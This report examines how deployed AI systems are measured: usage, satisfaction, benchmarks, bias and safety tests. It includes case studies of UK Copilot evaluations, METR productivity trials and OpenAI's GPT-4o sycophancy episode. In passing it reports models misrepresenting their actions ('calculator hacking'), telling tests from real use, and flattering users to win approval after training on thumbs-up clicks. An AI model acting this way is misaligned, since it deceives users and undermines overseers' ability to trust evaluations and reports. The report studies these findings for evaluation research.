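# Measuring deployed AI systems for governance: bias, performance and safety evaluation compared with usage and satisfaction

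## What is measured once an AI system is in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after people start using it for real work. Software companies monitored their products long before modern AI, mainly to check that a service was running and responding quickly. An AI system can pass both checks and still do its job badly. A chatbot may answer instantly and be wrong, and a program that screens job applicants may run for years without crashing while rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men.

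The owner of a deployed AI system usually knows how many people use it and whether they like it. Regulators need to know whether it works, which people it treats worse and what harm it does. Auditors, who work outside the team that runs the system and assess it against stated criteria, need to know the same things. Some governments now require monitoring by law, but the requirement leaves open which numbers to collect.

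### Six kinds of measure

| Measure | Question | Who usually holds the data | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metric: a count of active users, queries or rides | How much do people use the system? | The operator | Whether the system works |
| Satisfaction measure: survey scores, thumbs-up clicks | Do users like it? | The operator, or whoever runs the survey | Errors that users fail to notice, and effects on people who never touch the system |
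| Performance benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with known answers | How well does the system do these tasks? | Anyone with access to the system and the test | How it does on the inputs that real users supply |
| Bias test: a comparison of decisions or errors between groups of people | Does the system treat some groups worse? | The operator, who often lacks data on group membership | Which differences count as unfair |
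| Safety evaluation: a test for harmful behavior, usually on chosen difficult cases | Can the system do harm, and does it? | The developer and any outside testers it admits | How often harm occurs in ordinary use |
| Outcome measure: a count of injuries, correct diagnoses or other real events | What happened in the world because of the system? | Hospitals, police and public agencies as often as the operator | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |

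Operators can collect usage metrics with almost no effort because the software logs each query as it runs. These metrics are also easy to mistake for proof of quality, even for people who sell monitoring tools. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) is a literature review that covers tools for monitoring deployed models. Most of its sources on generative AI describe real-world use and offer no evaluation. One vendor reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another has monitored more than 10 billion inferences (single runs of a model), but neither figure shows whether the tool catches faults.

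A thumbs-up records only how a user felt when they clicked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

In benchmarks and safety evaluations, the tester picks the inputs, which limits what the results can show. For the mental-health tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI deliberately picked cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to build a test meant to drive improvement, but a 10% failure rate on such a test does not directly measure how many users encounter a failure.

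Bias is hard to test in deployed systems because many operators do not know who their users are. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts users by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine, because the company does not collect their gender. An auditor who wanted to compare ChatGPT's error rates for men and women would also have to guess gender from names. Even with good data, the auditor would need to choose among definitions of fairness that can conflict.

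Outcome measures come closest to what a regulator wants to know, but they are the hardest to get. The outcomes may be rare or slow to appear, and the records often belong to someone else. To attribute an outcome to the system, an analyst also needs a comparison group of similar people or cases without the system to estimate what would have happened anyway.

For most of these measures, the system's operator has the best data and also a stake in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a tension between access and independence. They want operators to disclose how they define events and choose comparisons, and outsiders to repeat the work where possible. They would still let operators do the analysis, since in many cases nobody else could.

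### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers now routinely test AI systems before release, but for several reasons these tests don't establish how a system will behave once it is in use.

Real inputs differ from test inputs and keep changing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series. They looked at kinds of misbehavior whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and checked whether pre-release tests had predicted the direction of the change. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got the direction right 54% of the time, about the same as chance. The researchers also took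 ordinary conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method got the direction right 92% of the time on the same categories.

For GPT-5.4, the second method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the real rate was 35.2. Misbehavior rates also changed while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of this. A rate measured in the launch week can therefore be out of date a few months later.

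Models can also tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgments seem to have been based on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but the possibility that it does makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

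Test results also depend on chance, because a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs. The differences add up when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions such as searches and edits. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents followed an average of between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions for every ten runs of the same task. Inconsistent agents were also more likely to fail. Testers who run each task only once can miss such failures, because an agent that fails one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single trial.

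An AI system's output usually has an effect only through what people do with it. A correct alert doesn't help a patient if the nurse has learned to ignore it, and a mediocre translation may do no damage if a fluent colleague checks it. Tests of the model alone leave out these people and the software and office routines around them.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

The most systematic account of the problem comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the report NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. For that report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop was for federal agencies, another for invited outside experts, and a larger one for the NIST AI Consortium. The authors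 put total attendance at over 250, although the figures they give for the three meetings (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays up across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency
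- security: exposure to attack and misuse
- compliance: adherence to laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing

None of the six is devoted to bias. The closest item in the report is a participant's question, listed under large-scale impacts, about how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others.

The central finding is that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring but lack trusted methods and standards for it. One participant remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is partly because measures depend on the use, so a metric built for one setting may mean little in another. Ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers, is also scarce. A live chatbot has no answer key like a benchmark's, and checking its answers by hand is slow and expensive. Without such a record,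 an operator can struggle to notice drift, the gradual loss of performance as real-world conditions diverge from the data used to build the system.

User feedback is a poor substitute. Participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. They also raised two hazards familiar from other fields: Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. Usage metrics are exposed to both because they are a common business target and the most plentiful data an operator has.

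Rao and colleagues left out adoption measures because they wanted to cover the monitoring of an AI system itself, and they treated the spread of AI through the economy as a separate subject. Other official guidance includes measures of use. *Statement 12* of the Australian government's AI standard tells agencies to choose several complementary metrics, on the grounds that a single one could create false confidence. Its options include daily active users and session length, alongside measures of performance, bias and safety. The difference makes sense because an agency that has paid for a tool has good reason to ask whether its staff use it, while a body concerned with whether systems work can leave that question to others.

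The NIST report is best read as an account of what practitioners find difficult. Its evidence consists of workshop notes and literature excerpts, and it does not test any monitoring method or estimate how common each problem is.

### What usage data are good for

Usage data still have a place in governance. OpenAI Signals, for example, is a public data series launched in February for policymakers, researchers and workers (OpenAI, 2026). Automated classifiers sort a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, purpose, and whether the user is asking for information, having a task done or expressing a feeling. OpenAI publishes aggregates by age group, region, and work or private use. It adds calibrated random noise to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy, to prevent anyone from identifying individuals.

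Usage figures show who is using a system, where, and for what. They help regulators decide where to look and testers decide what to test. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests had grown to 7.8% of messages worldwide. A safety evaluation with only text tasks would therefore leave out about one message in thirteen.

Usage data also supply the denominators needed to calculate complaint rates. Suppose one chatbot draws 200 complaints of dangerous advice in a month and a rival draws 50. If 10 million people use the first and 1 million use the second, the rates are 20 and 50 complaints per million users, so the second has the worse record despite drawing fewer complaints. A system with more users has more opportunities to fail, however reliable it is, and Lin and colleagues call neglecting this "exposure mismatch".

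How common a problem appears also depends on whether the rate is a share of users or of messages. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. The user rate is equivalent to about 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

The charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, show shares of messages and rank countries by messages per person, but give no totals from which an outsider could calculate a rate of harm. They cover consumer accounts but not business accounts or the coding tool Codex. OpenAI also excludes users who give their age as under 18, a group that child-safety regulators would especially want data on.

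Usage data don't show why usage changes. According to OpenAI, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. They may have found more uses for ChatGPT or come to depend on it, or they may be asking again because the first answer was poor.

### Rare harms and false alarms

An investigator who has a denominator must still count the harm. No human team can read millions of conversations, so operators use automated detectors, which sometimes flag harmless conversations. When the harm is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

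If 500 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, the base rate (how common something is in the population examined) is 0.05%. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful conversations has a true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, its false positive rate is 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
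| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Here it is 450 divided by 10,445, or about 4%. A reviewer working through the flags would read some 23 conversations for each harmful one. Written generally, with *b* for the base rate:

precision = (true positive rate × *b*) ÷ (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

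The formula shows that precision depends on both the detector and the population it is used on. In a setting where 5% of conversations are harmful, the same detector's precision rises to about 83%. Precision in ordinary use can therefore be much lower than the figure a vendor reports from a test set with many harmful examples.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, hides the problem. This detector is right about 99.0% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.95% and find none of the harm. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public agencies that buy AI, gives 85% to 100% as a generally good range for accuracy and 70% to 100% for precision. This detector's accuracy is well within the guide's range, but its precision is below it.

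False alarms also distort estimates of how common a harm is. Counting flags alone would put the share of harmful conversations at 1.04%, about 21 times the true share. An analyst who knows the true and false positive rates can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the two rates, which gives the correct figure of 0.05%. But if the analyst believes the false positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate becomes 0.16%, more than three times the true share. This is why OpenAI warns that, for very rare conversations, small differences in measurement can substantially change the numbers it reports.

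An operator can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the GovAI Coalition's example, mistaking some deer for people is acceptable in a system that counts hikers in the woods for safety, because overlooking a person is worse. A gunshot detector has less tolerance for either error, because missed shots and false alarms both make it ineffective.

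### Whether a number measures what people take it to measure

A number is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Even an accurate count can be invalid and mislead people. The number of flags in the example above is a valid measure of a reviewer's workload, but not of harm unless it is corrected.

Lin and colleagues argue that this kind of slippage is common with deployed systems, because operators collect logs and incident reports for debugging or legal compliance and others later use them to compare products. They advise starting with the claim someone wants to make and then asking what evidence would support it, including which events count, over how much use, in what conditions and compared with what. Some of that evidence has to be planned for, because later analysis cannot recover a system's first-year failure rate if nobody logged how much people used it that year.

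Benchmarks raise the same issue in a harder form, because they often aim to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or bias, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists faced this problem when they began testing personality, and they use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies their criteria to language models. For instance, a test should cover all the important aspects of the quality, and its results should agree with those of other tests for similar qualities but not with those of tests for dissimilar ones. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarizes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Slightly under half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity.

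In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks well on one should tend to rank well on the other. Safety benchmarks often did not agree in this way. The researchers note that a broad concept such as bias may have several parts that need not vary together, which could explain the disagreement. They also found that the scoring method strongly affected the results. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-text answers tended to agree with one another, even when they were supposed to measure different things.

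BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a buyer who compares those reports may mainly be learning which model reasons better.

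## Microsoft 365 Copilot in UK government: usage, satisfaction and time saved

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It drafts emails in Outlook, summarizes meetings in Teams and searches the files an employee has permission to open. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government trialled it with 20,000 staff in 12 organizations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). All three evaluations studied the same product in overlapping periods, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on the method.

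| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main source of data | 7,115 survey responses | 300 one-week diaries | 1,716 survey responses |
| Comparison group | None | 11 people, for interviews and observed tasks only | 2,535 staff without Copilot |
| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied | 95% satisfied |
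| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | 19 minutes a day |

### How many people used it

The Government Digital Service counted license holders as active if they had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, and about 80% were active for most of the trial. The Department for Business and Trade also used data from Microsoft's dashboard, but measured use over shorter periods. In an average week 64% of its license holders used Copilot, and on an average working day 30% did. Differences between departments may explain some of the gap between 80% and 64%, but the 64% and 30% figures cover the same people in the same months and differ only in the length of the period. These license holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or little more than one a day. An official who sees only the 80% figure could easily conclude that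 most staff rely on Copilot.

The dashboard also does not record the use of AI tools that the department did not supply. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants. Of these, 30% used AI in their work, and 59% of those users at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided.

### How survey answers became 26 minutes a day

Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. Respondents chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, which they said would come to 13 working days a year. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving.

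The Digital Service noted that these savings were self-reported and that it could not establish how people had spent the time saved. Microsoft has used the figure with more confidence. In its *AI Data Drop*, it equates the savings with giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back, every year, and promises leaders "measurable ROI" (return on investment). The 1,130 comes from crediting all 20,000 license holders with 13 days each and dividing the total by 230 working days. This assumes that the nearly 13,000 people who did not answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. If they had saved nothing, the average across all license holders would be about 9 minutes a day, even if every survey answer was accurate.

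Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework* reports that the 26-minute figure also appears in an official framework for estimating the benefits of digital projects. In its press release on the trial, the UK government presented the work as part of an effort to save £45 billion.

Satisfaction was high in all three evaluations. In the cross-government survey, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 95% were satisfied. The Department for Business and Trade reported a lower figure, partly because its denominator included the 19% of people who skipped the question. Among those who gave a rating, about 89% were satisfied.

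### Why the survey answers may be too favorable

People who get a trial license are rarely typical of the workforce. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 70% of the licenses went to volunteers. The Department for Work and Pensions gave out its licenses first come, first served, often to staff whom a manager or colleague had put forward. This self-selection favors staff who already like new technology, and they may get more out of the tool or describe it more favorably. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges the same weakness in its own Copilot trial, whose participants nominated themselves.

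License holders with nothing to report may not bother to answer a survey, which causes non-response bias. Only 2% of respondents to the Government Digital Service survey had not used Copilot at all, yet the dashboard classed about 20% of license holders as inactive over a typical 30 days. The two measures differ, since someone could try Copilot in October and then give up, but the gap suggests that people who made little use of it mostly ignored the survey. The Department for Business and Trade saw a similar pattern. Randomly chosen staff held about 30% of its licenses but supplied only 18% of the diaries, so volunteers were roughly twice as likely to return one.

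Some survey respondents also tend to agree with statements or answer positively regardless of what they think, which researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence bias. In a survey by the Department for Work and Pensions, 73% of users agreed that Copilot had improved the overall quality of their work. The department warns that a wish to keep Copilot may have influenced users' answers about time saved, and 77% said they were extremely interested in having their license extended.

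Even typical, careful respondents have trouble estimating how much time Copilot saved them, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

### How the Department for Business and Trade tested its own figures

The Business and Trade evaluators expected some of these problems. Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, explained that the department would watch people do the same task with and without Copilot in order to verify the savings that users claimed. Its method had four parts:

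1. The dashboard supplied the share of license holders who used Copilot each week, each day and in each Microsoft program.
2. For one week in November 2024, license holders kept a diary in a spreadsheet. They listed every task for which they used Copilot, how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken otherwise, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.
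3. In early 2025, researchers interviewed 13 users. They also questioned six colleagues without licenses, five of them in a focus group and one by email.
4. Eleven people then did fictional work tasks while a researcher watched, six of them with Copilot and five without.

The diaries recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. For each one, the analysts calculated the time saved by subtracting the time taken from the estimated time without Copilot. They removed some entries that were plainly wrong, such as savings entered in minutes where the form asked for hours. If someone did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts then replaced the saving with the time spent, as a negative number. Neither of the other evaluations included this correction.

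Suppose an employee records three tasks, with savings of 20, 20 and 15 minutes. The average saving is 18.3 minutes. The third task took 15 minutes with Copilot, against an estimated 30 without. If the employee threw the result away, the 15 minutes spent on it were wasted, so the task counts as a loss of 15 minutes and the average falls to (20 + 20 − 15) ÷ 3 = 8.3 minutes.

The correction mattered a great deal in the real data. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2.0 hours per task to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Image generation went from 1.5 hours saved to 0.5 hours lost. Drafting documents kept the largest saving, slipping only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Weighting the tasks by how often people recorded them, the overall average drops from about 63 minutes per task to about 27. (This leaves out proofreading, for which the department published no uncorrected figure.)

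The rule probably undervalues new tasks. If Copilot writes up a meeting that nobody would otherwise have recorded, the notes may be useful, but the rule counts only the time spent producing them. The main uncertainty also remains, because every remaining saving depends on someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

In the observed tasks, a researcher timed each person from the recording instead of relying on estimates. A second researcher, who did not know which people had used Copilot, scored the results for accuracy and quality from 1 to 5.

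| Task | Average time with Copilot | Without | Accuracy with Copilot | Without | Quality with Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

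Copilot users summarized reports in less than a third of the time and did it better. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate. In PowerPoint, they finished almost eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while people without Copilot got a perfect score. A survey about speed alone would have made this look like a success, even though fixing the slides could easily have used up the time saved.

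Only three people with Copilot and three without did the Excel and PowerPoint tasks, and three with and two without did the other two tasks. One slow reader among the two without Copilot could account for much of the difference in summarizing. The department tried to match people by role and grade, but it says differences in skill may have affected the results and advises caution.

The department is less cautious in its conclusion. It argues that bias had little effect on the reported savings because the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries. But two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries, as the department points out earlier in its evaluation. Diarists reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, whereas the observed users took longer. The diaries showed no saving for presentations, but the observed users were faster.

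The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without licenses had noticed no improvement in the people around them. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the evaluators collected too little data on it to show whether output rose. Some interviewees used the time they saved for strategic work, others for training or a lunchtime walk. In September 2025 the department was still working out whether Copilot was worth its cost, according to Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*.

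### Adding a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions was the only one of the three to survey a large number of people without Copilot. It sent a second survey to 9,300 staff, chosen at random within grades and business areas to resemble the license holders, and 2,535 replied. Both groups said how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

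Users and non-users differed in other ways that affect the time they spend, so the analysts used regression, a statistical method that estimates the difference between groups while adjusting for other characteristics the survey measured. In effect, it compares users with non-users of the same grade, age and type of job. The department fixed its main tests before collecting data, so the analysts could not choose them afterward to get a flattering result.

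Without adjustment, users appeared to save 10 minutes. When the analysts adjusted for business area, grade, gender, age, job type and health, the estimate stayed between 10 and 12 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy refining an email, and that this had hidden part of the saving.

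That may be true, but the estimate rises by more than half when analysts add a single variable, initial interest in Copilot, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well the survey measured that interest. Users had to recall, after months with Copilot, how interested they had been when they first heard of it, and their experience since then may have changed their answers. The groups also differed most on this variable. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), holding a license had an association of 0.48 with initial interest, against 0.16 or less with grade, job role and age. When most of the enthusiasts are in one group, regression has few similar people to compare. It also cannot adjust for things the survey did not measure, such as motivation. The department's 95% confidence interval, from 17 to 22 minutes, reflects only chance variation in who answered the survey.

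The same adjustments moved the job satisfaction result in the opposite direction. Users scored 0.70 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale before any adjustment and 0.56 points higher after all of them. About a fifth of the apparent benefit therefore came from other measured differences between the groups.

The meaning of the 19 minutes is also unclear. The department calls it the average saving per day across the eight tasks. Its separate estimates for those tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching and average 19.4, so the 19 minutes looks like the average saving on each task. Adding the eight estimates would give 155 minutes a day, which is hard to reconcile with only 30% of users saying they saved more than an hour. Either way, the figure is not comparable with the Digital Service's 26 minutes.

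The evaluations also differ on which tasks benefit. At the Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot saved an estimated 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings but only 9 on summarizing them. In the Department for Business and Trade diaries, scheduling with Copilot took over half an hour longer per task, though only 14 entries covered it, while summarizing meetings was among the tasks that saved the most time. The two evaluations covered different staff and used different units, but their results conflict on where Copilot is most useful.

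Some non-users of Copilot in a survey like this may use a chatbot on their own initiative, as Hill's figures suggest. The survey would then be comparing Copilot with a mixture of other tools, and would understate AI's overall benefit to staff.

### What random allocation adds

Analysts can avoid most of these adjustments by assigning the tool at random. Enthusiasts and skeptics are then equally likely to get it, so with enough people, those with and without the tool will be alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

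The best-known trial of this kind for AI at work comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

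Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. For work that would take 100 minutes unaided, they would have needed 119 minutes but thought they had finished in 80. Economists and machine-learning researchers had also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

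The programmers timed themselves, so this trial also relied partly on self-reports, although most recorded their screens. Unlike the Copilot survey respondents, they only had to note how long a task took, not imagine how long it would have taken otherwise, because the other half of the tasks provided the comparison. Their beliefs about the overall effect, which are the equivalent of the Copilot survey answers, were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

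The study is relevant to the Copilot evaluations because it shows that skilled people can work with a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it sped them up. It does not show that civil servants were slower with Copilot. The programmers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, and a newcomer might gain more from AI. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

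The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

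In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's first trial had already described holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Self-selection probably inflates the apparent benefit in the Copilot surveys, where enthusiasts came forward, and reduces it in METR's second trial, where they stayed away.

Time was also hard to measure because programmers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, and then struggled to say how long either job had taken. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by person would ease some of the problems caused by participants choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without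 AI.

A government department is in some ways better placed than METR to run such a trial, because it decides who gets a license. If more people apply than there are licenses, it can allocate them by lottery and compare the applicants who got one with those who didn't. The Department for Business and Trade unintentionally came close to doing this when it picked roughly 300 license holders at random. But it did not give the diary's questions to a matching group it had not picked, so the random selection made the sample more representative but did not provide a comparison.

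Newer official work has so far improved modestly in method. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that the department developed in-house. The government published it in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. Under the plan that Chivite-Matthews and colleagues described in 2025, users would answer a survey both before and after they got access. None of the three Copilot evaluations had such a baseline. A baseline shows whether answers changed, but it does not separate the effect of the tool from that of anything else that happened in those months. The methods that Chivite-Matthews and colleagues listed did not include random allocation.

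Comparison groups become harder to find as access spreads. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rollout began in June 2026, after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day. An organization that cannot supply everyone at once can still choose at random which teams go first and compare them with those still waiting. Once everyone has the tool, an experiment would require some staff to give it up, and many would probably object, given that 82% of civil servants did not want to go back.

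### What surveys do well

The departments would have learned more about time saved from random allocation, but the surveys and diaries produced useful information that a randomized trial might have missed. Surveys and diaries are also cheap. The Digital Service heard from more than 7,000 people in 14 professions within a three-month trial, whereas METR's first study paid 16 programmers $150 an hour.

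Surveys can reveal differences between users that an average hides. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to consider explicitly how effects vary between groups. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff, including those with conditions such as dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues and more likely to recommend it. The statistical evidence is weaker than the department's summary implies. The difference in satisfaction passed only a 90% confidence test, which about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, and the department ran dozens of comparisons. The difference in willingness to recommend passed at 95%. The interviews make the finding more believable because they suggest reasons for it, including two benefits that measuring time saved would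 not have captured. A user with dyslexia felt more confident about writing reports, and one with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate on every word of a meeting for fear of missing something.

Users are also good at noticing which tasks a tool does badly. In the Business and Trade diaries, fewer than 1% of respondents were dissatisfied with Copilot overall, but respondents were dissatisfied with 36% of its attempts at scheduling and 23% of its presentations. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions complained about how it handled data in Excel, the program in which observed Copilot users did worse than colleagues without it. Evaluators can use complaints like these to decide which tasks to test under observation. Business and Trade used its diaries to choose its four observed tasks, three for their large time savings and the fourth, presentations, for its poor ones.

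Asking users about errors works less well. When the Department for Business and Trade asked whether Copilot had ever presented false or misleading information as fact, 22% of diarists said yes, 43% said no, and most of the rest were unsure or did not answer. The 43% includes anyone who was given false information and believed it. Some users told interviewers that they did not check every output, particularly those they did not plan to share.

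## ChatGPT: user approval and the measurement of rare harms

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

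Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. OpenAI used its users' approval both to train its product and to decide whether to release it, while the UK departments that tried Copilot used satisfaction scores only to judge a finished product.

### How thumbs-up clicks became part of training

In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes responses to prompts and a scoring system rates them. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, weighted by the developer. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

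These clicks are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks.

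Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, covered areas such as math, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
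- Expert testers spent time talking to the model and judged how it behaved.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their clicks, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether it had improved. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, that flattery would have improved its results on the test.

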